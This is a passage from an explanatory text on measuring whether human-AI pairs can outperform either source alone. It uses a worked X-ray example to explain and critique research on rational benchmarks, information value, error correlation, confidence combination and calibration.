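The ceiling can even rise when the human contributes less. Replacing the doctor with the coin toss described earlier would raise it to 92.5%, because the coin would be right about roughly 75 of the 150 X-rays that the model misreads, but nobody could use the coin to improve on the model. A high ceiling therefore shows only that the pair's errors fall on different cases, though a low one is good evidence that they can't gain much by choosing between their answers.

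### The attainable gain

A more useful limit accounts for what the person choosing could know. In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the model's answer, and must adopt one of the two answers. The decision-maker knows how often the human and the model are each right in every kind of case it can distinguish from this information, but not who is right in a particular case.

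If the rational decision-maker had to choose one source and follow it every time, the best possible score would be that of the better source. Guo and colleagues call this the *rational baseline*, $R_\varnothing$. The *rational benchmark*, $R$, is the best possible score when the choice can depend on the case. If $s$ stands for a recognisable kind of case, then for a task scored by accuracy

$$R = \sum_s P(s)\,\max\big(P(\text{human right} \mid s),\ P(\text{model right} \mid s)\big)$$

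The difference, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the *attainable gain*, which Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation.

Suppose 50 of the 170 disagreements between the doctor and the model concern X-rays of poor image quality, which anyone can see when making the decision. The doctor is right in 40 of these, and the model is right in 100 of the other 120.

| Disagreements | Doctor right | Model right | Best choice |
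|---|---|---|---|
| Poor image (50) | 40 | 10 | Follow the doctor |
| Other images (120) | 20 | 100 | Follow the model |

The best rule gets 140 disagreements right (40 + 100), plus the 740 X-rays that both read correctly, or 880 in total. The rational benchmark is therefore 88%, which is 3 points above the model's baseline of 85%. This attainable gain is half of the ceiling's 6-point margin. The assisted doctor described earlier reached 84.8%, 3.2 points below the benchmark. Such a shortfall can come from following the model too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

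Information is useful here only if it identifies a group of disagreements in which the weaker source is more often right. Suppose instead that the doctor were right in 20 of the 50 poor-quality disagreements and 40 of the other 120. Image quality would still be related to how often the doctor was right, but the model would be right more often in both groups. The attainable gain would therefore be zero, although the oracle ceiling would still be 91%.

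The 88% is the limit when image quality is the only cue. A doctor who could also tell which fractures the model tends to miss might do better. The hospital could reach 88% without showing the doctor the model's answer, by recording both answers separately and having a computer apply the rule. This may be more reliable than asking a doctor to remember the rule.

### Estimating the gain without overfitting

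The 3-point gain comes from disagreements on only 50 X-rays. If researchers chose image quality as the cue before looking at the results, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. A pilot of 100 X-rays would contain about five such disagreements, too few to show whether the rule works.

Looking through the results for a cue is more dangerous. Suppose researchers sort the 170 disagreements at random into 34 groups of five and, in each group, pick the doctor or the model, whichever was right more often. The doctor will be right more often in some groups by luck, so the apparent gain will average about 1.2 points. If every X-ray forms its own group, the apparent gain is the full 6 points, because the rule is just a record of who was right on each one. This is *overfitting*, and in this extreme case it makes the rational benchmark equal to the oracle ceiling. To avoid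 counting such false gains, researchers can find the rule on one set of cases and measure its accuracy on another.

With images or text, almost every case is unique, so overfitting is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper estimate, they treat the observed cases as the true distribution, which lets the rational decision-maker learn from each case individually. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases into a limited number of clusters, find the better source in each cluster, and use separate training and test sets to check that the clusters are not too fine. The lower estimate tends to be too low because clustering discards information.

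Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI consistently outperformed people. Even the upper estimate of the benchmark was barely above the AI's own score, so no explanation or training could have made human and AI together much better than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

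On the law-school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues used, by contrast, people working with the AI achieved complementarity but gained only a small part of the improvement that the benchmark suggested was possible. The upper estimate probably exaggerates what they missed. With only 20 questions, a decision-maker who has learned from the data knows which ones the AI gets wrong, which no participant could have known. Guo and colleagues report that the lower estimate supports the same conclusions, so the finding that there was substantial room for improvement is more credible than the size of the gap. An upper estimate is most informative when it is close to the baseline, as in the hotel experiment, because the true benchmark must then also be close to the baseline.

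### Information that people's decisions do not yet contain

The rational benchmark is restricted to picking one of two answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, drop this restriction. They ask how much a new piece of information could improve decisions beyond what one could already achieve by making the best use of existing decisions. If $D$ is a set of decisions, $V$ is the new information and $R(\cdot)$ is the best expected score that someone could achieve with the information in the brackets, the value of $V$ is

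$$\mathrm{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value. An "agent" can be a person, a model or a pair, so the same formula measures what a model adds to doctors and what doctors add to a model. $R(D)$ can be higher than the score the decisions earned. For example, a forecaster who was wrong about rain every day would score zero, but someone who always predicted the opposite would be right every day.

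In the X-ray example, suppose all the proportions are the same whichever answer the model gives. The best use of the model's answers alone gives 85% accuracy. Adding the doctor's answer doesn't help, because the model is right in most disagreements, so the best policy is still to follow it. Adding image quality without the doctor's answer doesn't help either, provided the model is right on most poor images. Adding both raises accuracy to 88%.

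In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of this. The outcome depends only on whether two random bits, each 0 or 1, differ, so one bit is useless for predicting it without the other. To account for such combinations, they use the Shapley value, which is each piece of information's average contribution across all possible combinations with the others. Evaluators who test cues one at a time could discard the cue that would make the doctor's answer useful.

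### The algorithm and its weak points

To estimate ACIV, one needs a set of cases with the new information, the existing decision and the true outcome for each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a prediction algorithm to estimate the probability of each outcome from the existing decision and the new information together.
2. Train another to estimate it from the existing decision alone.
3. For every case, use each set of probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.
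4. Score both actions against the true outcome, subtract the score of the action chosen without the new information, and average the differences over all cases.

If the prediction algorithm has memorised the cases, the new information will appear more valuable than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore advise cross-validation, which tests the predictions on cases left out of the training. They also advise checking *calibration*, which is whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, because the procedure treats the predictions as true probabilities. They prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the value lost to poor calibration is at most twice the average calibration error.

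That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Guo and colleagues used three prediction algorithms to estimate the value of the information in a set of chest X-rays and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The largest estimate is over 40% higher than the smallest. Twice the calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.08, which is about half of the largest estimate and nearly all of the other two. Good calibration also doesn't show that an algorithm has found all the useful information. An algorithm that gave every patient the average probability of disease would be perfectly calibrated, but it would estimate that the X-rays had no value. Trying several algorithms at least shows how much the estimate depends on which one is used.

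The estimate also depends on the payoff function, which specifies how good or bad each decision is for each outcome. When all errors counted equally, the doctor's answer added nothing to the model's. Suppose instead that the hospital regards a missed fracture as five times as bad as a false alarm. It should then treat a patient for a fracture whenever the probability of one is above one in six, or about 17%. When the model answers "no fracture", the probability of a fracture is 15%, so the hospital would send the patient home based on the model's answer alone. If the doctor disagrees with the model, the probability rises to 60/170, or 35%, and the hospital should treat the patient. The doctor's answer now has value only because the payoff function changed.

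Hospitals often can't say exactly how much worse one error is than another, so Guo and colleagues repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds like the 17% above. If one model adds more information than another at every threshold, it is the better choice under any payoff function. If the ranking changes with the threshold, the hospital has to decide how to weigh the errors before it can pick a model.

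### What the method found in X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from a large Boston hospital. The task was to detect heart problems, and the correct answers came from blood tests rather than radiologists' judgement. The researchers trained five image-recognition models and compared them with radiologists' reports, written without AI help, on 12,229 other X-rays. They based the score on the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

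Each of the five models provided information missing from the radiologists' reports, with a value of at least 20% of the total available from the reports and all the models combined. The reports also contained information that each model lacked. VisionTransformer was the most informative model at every threshold tested, so the hospital could prefer it without first deciding how to weigh different errors.

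These figures probably overstate how much the models detect that radiologists don't. A computer program reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which discarded much of what the radiologist wrote. The radiologists were also writing ordinary reports and weren't trying to predict blood test results. They may therefore have noticed some of what the models added, even though the three labels did not record it.

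The deepfake study used data that Groh and colleagues collected from 5,524 people. Participants watched videos and said how likely each was to be fake, then saw the prediction of a model with an estimated accuracy of 65% and could revise their answer. The full information consisted of all these judgements plus seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

| Judgements | Approximate share of available information value |
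|---|---|
| People alone | 15% |
| Model alone | 65% |
| People with the model | 30% |

Participants saw the model's prediction, but their final answers contained less than half as much useful information as the prediction did. They must have ignored or diluted much of it, because the method makes the best use of whatever answers they gave and so already corrects for beliefs stated too strongly or too weakly.

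In the earlier analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues compared individual features and found that a flickering face would have added most to people's own judgements and least to the model's predictions. The model had apparently made good use of this clue, or a closely related one, while people had largely missed it. Seeing the model's predictions reduced this gap only slightly. Telling people to look for flickering might therefore help more than showing them the model's prediction as a percentage, although the analysis didn't test this.

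### Can experts distinguish cases that an algorithm cannot?

The X-ray results show that radiologists add information to the predictions of five particular models, but a better model might make that information redundant. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose a test of whether experts add anything that no model of a given type could provide.

If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell which of them is ill, the doctor must be using something that isn't in the X-ray, such as an examination of the patient. Real X-rays are never identical, so Alur and colleagues sort all the cases into groups whose members are *algorithmically indistinguishable* from one another. Within such a group, no model of the chosen type can make predictions that are more than very weakly related to the outcome. The researchers then check whether the expert's predictions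 are related to the outcome within each group.

To measure this relationship, they use the covariance, which is positive when a higher prediction tends to go with a positive outcome. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\hat Y$ the expert's prediction, and $\alpha$ the small covariance that the definition still permits between a model's predictions and the outcome. Alur and colleagues prove that within each group $k$, a simple straight-line formula based only on $\hat Y$ has a smaller average squared error than any model of the chosen type, by at least

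$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y, \hat Y)^2 - 2\alpha$$

Suppose a group contains 200 X-rays that the models can't tell apart, half of them with a fracture. The models' best prediction is a 50% chance for every patient, with an average squared error of 0.25. The doctor answers "fracture" for 60 of the 100 patients who have one and 40 of the 100 who don't. The covariance is 60/200 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so with $\alpha$ at zero the guaranteed improvement is 0.01. Predicting a 60% chance when the doctor says "fracture" and 40% otherwise achieves exactly that improvement, reducing the error to 0.24. A doctor who is right only 60% of the time can therefore be useful in cases where the models can only guess.

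Alur and colleagues also prove a limit for models that give yes-or-no answers. If some model of the chosen type could account for everything the expert knows about the outcome, the covariance in each group would be at most $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.002, the limit is 0.032, and the doctor's 0.05 exceeds it. But with only 200 X-rays, the 95% interval for the covariance runs from about 0.016 to 0.084, which includes the limit. The hospital would need roughly 700 X-rays in this group for a covariance of 0.05 to be clearly above the limit.

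Alur and colleagues applied the approach to X-rays of patients who might have atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. The gain in accuracy could be much smaller than 30 percentage points, since human judgement might help only a little in each case. The result suggests that a hospital could ask for a physician's opinion on some patients and rely on the algorithm for the rest.

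They also found that human judgement added substantial predictive value on cases where several models agreed. A hospital that consults doctors only when its models disagree could therefore miss some of this value.

A positive result can arise because the expert has information the model lacks (information asymmetry) or because the expert makes better use of the same information (capability asymmetry). If the only difference is capability, a more capable type of model might make the expert's input unnecessary. The test therefore has to specify which models the hospital could realistically use, and a hospital that switches to a different type should run it again.

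### Could they find an answer that neither had?

The oracle ceiling may be too low, because it counts every shared error as lost, and two people who are both wrong can sometimes work out the right answer together. Hemmer and colleagues allow for this by dividing the possible improvement over the better source into two parts. *Inherent potential* is the improvement available from picking the better of the two answers in each case. *Collaborative potential* is the error that would remain after that, which the pair could remove only by finding a better answer than either gave alone.

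They illustrate this with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The AI is more accurate, so the inherent potential is the eight cases that only the AI gets wrong, and the collaborative potential is the five shared errors. In the X-ray example, the inherent potential is the 60 errors that only the model makes, and the collaborative potential is the 90 shared errors.

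Hemmer and colleagues then imagine that the pair works together and makes nine errors. The pair corrects three of the eight cases in which the human had been right and solves three of the five that both had got wrong, but it gets two wrong that the AI had right. The three corrections are the inherent gain. The three new solutions minus the two new errors give a net collaborative effect of one case, so the total improvement is four cases.

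Their two experiments, on house prices and distorted images, provide some evidence on whether collaborative gains occur. The net collaborative effect was negative in all four conditions. It reduced accuracy by about $11,500 per house without the photograph and $12,800 with it, and by 1.8 percentage points on images with the ordinary model and 9.9 with the complementary model. Some people could still have found better answers, because the net effect also includes every case in which people did worse than the better source. For three of the 15 houses, the assisted estimates were on average more accurate than both the model's and people's own. For three of the images, individual participants also found a correct answer that neither they nor the model had previously given.

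The house price results are weak evidence of new insight. Suppose a house is listed at $700,000, a person guesses $600,000 and the model estimates $850,000. Averaging the two estimates gives $725,000, which is closer than either, but requires no understanding of why they disagreed. The image results are more informative, since people can't average a dog and an aeroplane. But participants might have corrected some of their mistakes just by looking at a picture again, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without the model. Neither experiment let people question the model or hear its reasons, so the results don't show how much discussion could achieve.

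New answers can also come from combining degrees of confidence. Suppose 10% of patients have a fracture, and the doctor and the model each put the chance at 40% for one patient. Each alone would answer "no fracture". But each estimate reflects evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 10% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by six. If their evidence is independent, the two together multiply the odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1, and the probability of a fracture is 80%. The combined probability would be much lower if both estimates came from the same faint line on the image. If the patient does have a fracture, a table of yes-or-no answers would count the case as a shared error, although the pair had enough information to get it right. ACIV can include such gains if the data record each party's confidence, because it doesn't restrict the decision to the two original answers.

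Trying to correct shared errors can also lead the doctor to abandon correct answers. When the doctor and the model in the X-ray example agree, they are right in 740 cases and wrong in 90. If the doctor starts to question these answers and abandons 1% of the correct ones, that loses 7.4 correct answers, and the doctor must correct more than 8% of the shared errors to make up for it. Discussion will therefore raise accuracy on these cases only if it makes the doctor over eight times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

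## When error overlap rules out a gain

The doctor and the model in the X-ray example share 90 errors, three times as many as chance would produce. If that much overlap ruled out complementarity, the hospital could stop testing. Several theoretical papers analyse how much overlap still allows complementarity. In these papers, whether a gain is possible depends less on how correlated the errors are than on what the person combining the two answers knows about that correlation.

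### Each source needs cases where it does better

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide a task into kinds of case. On kind $i$, the unaided human has an average error of $h_i$ and the algorithm $a_i$. The combined decision gives the human a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so its error is

$$c_i = w_i h_i + (1 - w_i)\,a_i$$

This assumes that the pair never does better on any kind of case than the better of the two does there. It also assumes that the weight depends only on the two error rates. If the algorithm's overall error $A$ is no higher than the human's overall error $H$, complementarity occurs exactly when

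$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,\ a_i - h_i) > (H - A)\,\overline{w}$$

where $\overline{w}$ is the human's average weight. The right-hand side is the cost of listening to the weaker source. To cover it, the human's weight has to be higher on the kinds of case where the algorithm does relatively badly. If the weight is the same everywhere, the covariance is zero and there can be no gain, however different the errors are. There can also be no gain if the algorithm is at least as good on every kind of case, because giving the human weight never helps.

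In the X-ray example, the doctor was right in 40 of the 50 disagreements over poor images and 20 of the other 120. Suppose the pair adopts the doctor's answer in a share $w_1$ of the first group and $w_2$ of the second, regardless of who is right. The pair then makes $30w_1 - 80w_2$ fewer errors than the model. To break even, it has to adopt the doctor's answer about 2.7 times as often on poor images as on the others. If the shares are 50% and 25%, the pair makes five more errors than the model. If they are 75% and 25%, it makes two or three fewer.

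A positive error correlation doesn't prevent this. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common kinds of patient. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50. In each row below, the combined decision gives the doctors' grade a weight of 25% for the first kind of patient and 75% for the second.

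| Doctors' error, kind 1 / kind 2 | Algorithm's error | Combined error | Average combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.48 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.45 |

Only the last two rows show complementarity. In the middle row, the doctors do worse on one kind of patient and the algorithm does worse on the other. In the last row, both do worse on the first kind, but the average combined error is the same as in the middle row because the gaps between them are unchanged: the algorithm is 0.95 grades better than the doctors on the first kind and 0.45 worse on the second.

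Even if a hospital finds that the model is better than the doctor on every kind of X-ray the hospital tests, it can't rule out a gain, because the doctor might recognise a smaller group, such as poor images of the wrist, on which the model is worse.

### Who gets the benefit

The same result creates a problem for fairness. If the pair improved on the unaided human for every kind of case, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every kind, which rules out complementarity. So a pair that achieves complementarity can't improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. The paper's introduction claims that at least one group does worse, but this doesn't follow from the proof, since the human could ignore the algorithm for that group.

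In the middle row of the table, the error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. That would be troubling if the two kinds of patient differed by race or sex. But the doctors and the algorithm together treat the two kinds almost equally, while the doctors alone had a gap of 0.80 grades and the algorithm alone had a gap of 0.60.

The last row shows the opposite. The algorithm alone has a gap of only 0.06 between the two kinds of patient. Adding the doctors reduces the average error by 0.05 but widens the gap to 0.64. A test should therefore report errors separately for any group of patients the hospital has reason to worry about.

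### How much confidence can add

With only yes-or-no answers, the best way to combine the doctor and the model is to follow the model every time. Confidence could improve on this by showing when the doctor is likely to be right in a disagreement. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to calculate the size of the improvement.

In their model, each source forms a score for every possible answer. The right answer gets a higher score on average, but the scores also contain random noise. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be the average advantage of the right answer for the human and the machine, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their noise. If someone knows all these quantities and combines the scores in the best possible way, the pair is as accurate as a single source with an advantage of

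$$r = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho\, d_H d_M}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is *latent*, which means that it describes the underlying scores rather than the final answers. It is usually larger than phi, because turning a score into a yes or no discards detail. In the X-ray example, phi is 0.42, but reproducing the four-cell table takes a latent correlation of about 0.68. Keeping the two accuracies at 80% and 85% and changing only the correlation gives these results:

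| Latent correlation between doctor and model | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% |
| 0.40 | 87.2% |
| 0.68 (original example) | 85.4% |
| 0.81 | 85.0% |

With the original overlap, a doctor who made perfect use of their own confidence and the model's would classify about four more X-rays per thousand correctly than the model alone. A real doctor would probably gain less, since people often treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

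The gain disappears at a correlation of 0.81, the ratio of the smaller advantage to the larger, but the formula implies that it would return at higher correlations. The doctor's score would then mostly reveal the noise in the model's score, which a computer could subtract. A doctor is unlikely to manage this by eye, so in practice more overlap means less gain.

Steyvers and colleagues asked when a human and a machine together beat both two humans and two machines. They also call this complementarity, although they compare the mixed pair with other pairs rather than with the better single source. Their comparison is useful to a hospital that can get two opinions. If a second model were as accurate as the first and had a latent correlation of 0.7 with it, the two models would reach 87.0%, compared with 85.4% for the doctor and one model. The doctor would be the better partner only if the doctor's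 latent correlation with the model were about 0.4 or lower.

They found about the same in their own data. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each trained in four versions, sorted the same photographs. The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person paired with a network often did better than either two people or two networks, but only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. When the network was AlexNet, which performed poorly, two people sometimes did better.

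Including confidence made the combined answers much more accurate. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the person's and the network's answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for the categories that each tended to confuse, accuracy reached 74.8%. A computer combined the answers and no one saw any advice, so these figures show the accuracy that the information made possible. They are a good reason to record how confident people are in each unaided answer during a pre-deployment test.

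### A proposed cut-off

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), a different team from the one behind the rational benchmark, make a stronger claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They argue that when the error correlation is at or above a threshold $\rho^*$, no rule for combining two answers and their confidence can beat the better source. If they were right, a tester could calculate phi, compare it with $\rho^*$ and perhaps cancel the rest of the study.

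Their approximate formula uses the two error rates $e_H$ and $e_M$, the smaller error rate $e^*$, the higher accuracy $a^*$ and the lower accuracy $a_-$. For the X-ray example, it gives

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{e^*\,(a_- - a^* + a^* a_-)}{e_H\, e_M} = \frac{0.15 \times (0.80 - 0.85 + 0.68)}{0.20 \times 0.15} = 3.15$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so this cut-off could never rule anything out. For two sources of equal accuracy $a$, the formula reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$, which passes 1 when accuracy is about 62%. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for sources near 50% accuracy. But the paper also uses a simplified version, $\rho^* \approx a$, to claim that two sources with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8. The full formula gives a cut-off of 3.2. The paper adds that nearly perfect sources need almost no correlation, which contradicts both versions, because in each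 the cut-off rises with accuracy.

There is also reason to doubt that a cut-off exists. When two sources are equally accurate, the formula from Steyvers and colleagues simplifies to $r = d\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. This is greater than $d$ whenever the correlation is below 1, so the best combination always improves on either source alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe two radiologists who are each 75% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.80, and say that they probably cannot improve through any use of their confidence. The formula implies that they could still reach about 75.2%. The practical advice is sound, though, because a gain of 0.2 points is probably too small to be worth paying for.

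The paper justifies the cut-off by arguing that highly correlated sources disagree mainly when both have low confidence, so neither is much more likely to be right. This explains why gains shrink as correlation rises, but not why they should reach zero before the correlation reaches 1, at least for equally accurate sources. The paper leaves its full derivations to an extended version.

The validation supports the trend more than the cut-off. Using the photograph data from Steyvers and colleagues, the paper reports an average gain of 4.2% for 2,153 human–AI pairs below the threshold and 0.3%, not significantly different from zero, for 1,847 pairs above it. A gradual decline would produce the same pattern when split into two groups. The total of 4,000 pairs is also puzzling, because the paper says that each person forms one pair with each model, and 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900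 pairs.

Predicted and observed team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, and the predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points on average. That may be accurate enough to rank pairs, but the error is large when the typical gain is about 4%.

The paper also reports larger gains when the two sources differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The gain rose from 2.1% in the lowest third of pairs to 5.8% in the highest. This finding is more useful to a tester than the cut-off because the X-ray hospital can check it directly. The hospital can group the 170 disagreements by how confident the doctor and the model were, then see whether the doctor is right more than half the time in any group. If so, and if the result holds on new X-rays, using confidence can produce a gain despite the correlation.

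### Good confidence scores are not enough

If the doctor and the model both give calibrated probabilities, it seems safe to average the two or follow whichever source is more certain, so the hospital might hope to skip this step.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. To meet their requirement, a rule only has to be at least as accurate as the worst source on every possible set of cases. They prove that the only rules that do this are those that essentially always follow the same source.

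In this small example of what can go wrong, the doctor and the model each give a probability of fracture for the same 140 X-rays. Each row lists two probabilities. For half of the X-rays in the row, the doctor gives the first probability and the model gives the second, and for the other half they swap. Both halves contain the same number of fractures.

| The two probabilities of a fracture | X-rays | Actual fractures |
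|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 110 | 100 |
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 4 |
| 90% and 40% | 10 | 8 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives an 80% chance of a fracture for 65 X-rays, and 52 of them show one. The doctor gives 90% for another 60, of which 54 show a fracture, and 40% for the remaining 15, of which 6 do. The model has the same counts at each probability. Answering "fracture" at 80% or 90% and "no fracture" at 40%, based on either one alone, would be right on 115 of the 140 X-rays, or 82.1%.

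Averaging the probabilities gives more than 50% in every row, so the combined answer is always "fracture". Following the more certain source has the same result. Either rule is right on only 112 X-rays, or 80%, which is worse than the doctor or the model alone.

The problem is in the second row, where one source gives 80% and the other 40%, but only 20% of the X-rays show a fracture. The 80% is accurate on average over all the X-rays that received it, but that average mostly reflects X-rays to which the other source gave 90%. In general, a probability that is calibrated by itself may no longer be calibrated once we know the other source's probability.

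The proof uses this freedom. Any rule that doesn't always follow the same source must sometimes depart from each of them. For each source, we can therefore construct a set of cases where the rule loses accuracy by departing from it and gains none elsewhere. Mixing these sets produces one on which the rule is less accurate than every source.

The one exception is when a calibrated source gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. The source is always right in those cases, so it can safely overrule the other. A probability of 95% would not be enough. Peng and colleagues compare the exception to sports officials leaving line calls to a machine when its result is certain.

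The theorem shows that the rule would fail on some set of cases, but the hospital's X-rays may not be such a set. It also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the score is the squared error of a probability, an average of the two probabilities never scores worse than the worse of the two. Finally, the theorem covers rules that use only the probabilities, whereas a doctor who looks at the X-ray again may learn something new.

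The way to avoid this problem is to learn how the two sources behave together. Anyone who had recorded the table above would know to answer "no fracture" in the second row. That policy is right on 124 X-rays, or 88.6%, well above either source. Peng and colleagues note that methods with guarantees rely either on data of this kind or on independence between the sources, which nobody can promise for a human and a model. This is a strong argument for testing people and the model on the same cases, because two separate calibration reports would have looked excellent here without revealing the 6.4-point gain.

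### When the model's quality is uncertain

Such a table often doesn't exist because the model or the task is new. A scientist can collect a model's predictions for a hundred proposed experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to learn which predictions were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in this position can be sure of benefiting from the model.

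They start with a person who predicts a number $\theta$ and wants to minimise the average squared error. The person's own forecast is $\phi_H$, scaled so that it is neither too extreme nor too cautious, and the model's is $\phi_{AI}$. The person knows how both forecasts vary and how they move together, but not how closely the model's forecast tracks the truth. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth, and $\gamma$ the highest plausible covariance between the two forecasts' errors. Giving the model's forecast some positive weight is guaranteed to help if and only if

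$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

The fraction on the right measures how noisy the human is. With the assumed scaling, it equals the share of the variation in $\theta$ that the human's forecast leaves unexplained. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, $\gamma$ is zero or below, and any model with some minimum accuracy will help. If they are positively correlated, the model will help only if the human is noisy enough or the model is accurate enough.

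The guaranteed reduction in squared error is the squared difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of the model's forecast. In the table below, the truth and the model's forecast both have a variance of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

| Variation the human explains | Minimum covariance of model with truth ($\delta$) | $\gamma$ must be below | Guaranteed cut in the human's error |
|---|---|---|---|
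| 90% | 0.5 | 0.05 | None |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 8.9% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 12.1% |

If $\gamma$ were −0.1 instead, the guaranteed cut in the second row would be 22.5%.

Under the paper's assumptions, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the model's forecast covary more with the truth than with the person's forecast. In the second row, the two forecasts have a covariance of 0.4, just below the 0.5 that the model is sure to have with the truth. The person can measure the covariance between the two forecasts without knowing any outcomes. A model that closely agrees with the person may simply be repeating the person's mistakes, so it has to be very good before it is safe to give it any weight.

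This guarantee compares performance with that of the unaided person, so it covers augmentation but not complementarity as defined earlier. Byun and Wilder extend the guarantee to decisions about whether to invest in a project, where the rule overrides the person's decision only if even a pessimistic reading of the model's forecast supports doing so.

Knowing the outcomes removes most of the difficulty. If someone knows how the human's forecasts, the model's forecasts and the outcomes vary together, the model's forecast helps whenever it contains any information that the human's lacks, even if their errors are positively correlated. A hospital with 1,000 X-rays and confirmed diagnoses is much closer to knowing this than the scientist is.

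### Error correlations in forecasting data

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two datasets. The first contained 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They compared these with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5. In the second, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions.

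| Instruction to the model | Error correlation, future events | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate people's error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a person | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore background information | 0.967 | not tested |

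The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and dataset tested, when GPT-5-mini was told to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments. Its forecasts became less accurate but more useful to people. Combining them with people's forecasts gave a squared error 6.5% lower than that of people's forecasts after rescaling, compared with 2.7% lower using the model's ordinary forecasts. For future events, no instruction lowered the combined error by more than 1%.

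The figure of 0.963 may overstate how similar the forecasts are, because subtracting the same yes-or-no outcome from two probabilities makes their errors look alike. Two forecasters who choose probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, will have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if the events happen half the time. The theory's $\gamma$ avoids this problem by holding the outcome fixed, which the reported correlations do not do.

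The accuracy figures for future events are also strange. People's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 before rescaling and GPT-5's had 0.451, while always answering 50% would give 0.25 or less. GPT-5's error fell to 0.216 when it was told to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Perhaps these questions misled nearly everyone, but a coding error in the data would also explain the figures. The survey results don't have this problem and are the better guide, though they come from only 43 experiments.

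Byun and Wilder tested whether the best weights for combining people's judgements with the model's on some topics would work on others. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights learned from other topics produced about six times the squared error of those learned from the same topic. For experiments on gender norms, weights from other topics did slightly better. Each topic has only a handful of experiments, so the figures for single topics are unreliable. But nothing Byun and Wilder measured consistently predicted where borrowed weights would do badly, so a tester who borrows an error correlation from a similar task has no good way of knowing whether it still applies.

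## What better understanding of the model's errors could add

Image quality is a good guide to whether the doctor or the model is right when they disagree about an X-ray. Someone who used it perfectly would reach 88% accuracy, but the assisted doctor reached only 84.8%. The doctor may have followed the model too often, too rarely or on the wrong X-rays, and the remedy depends on which of these happened.

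### Two kinds of loss

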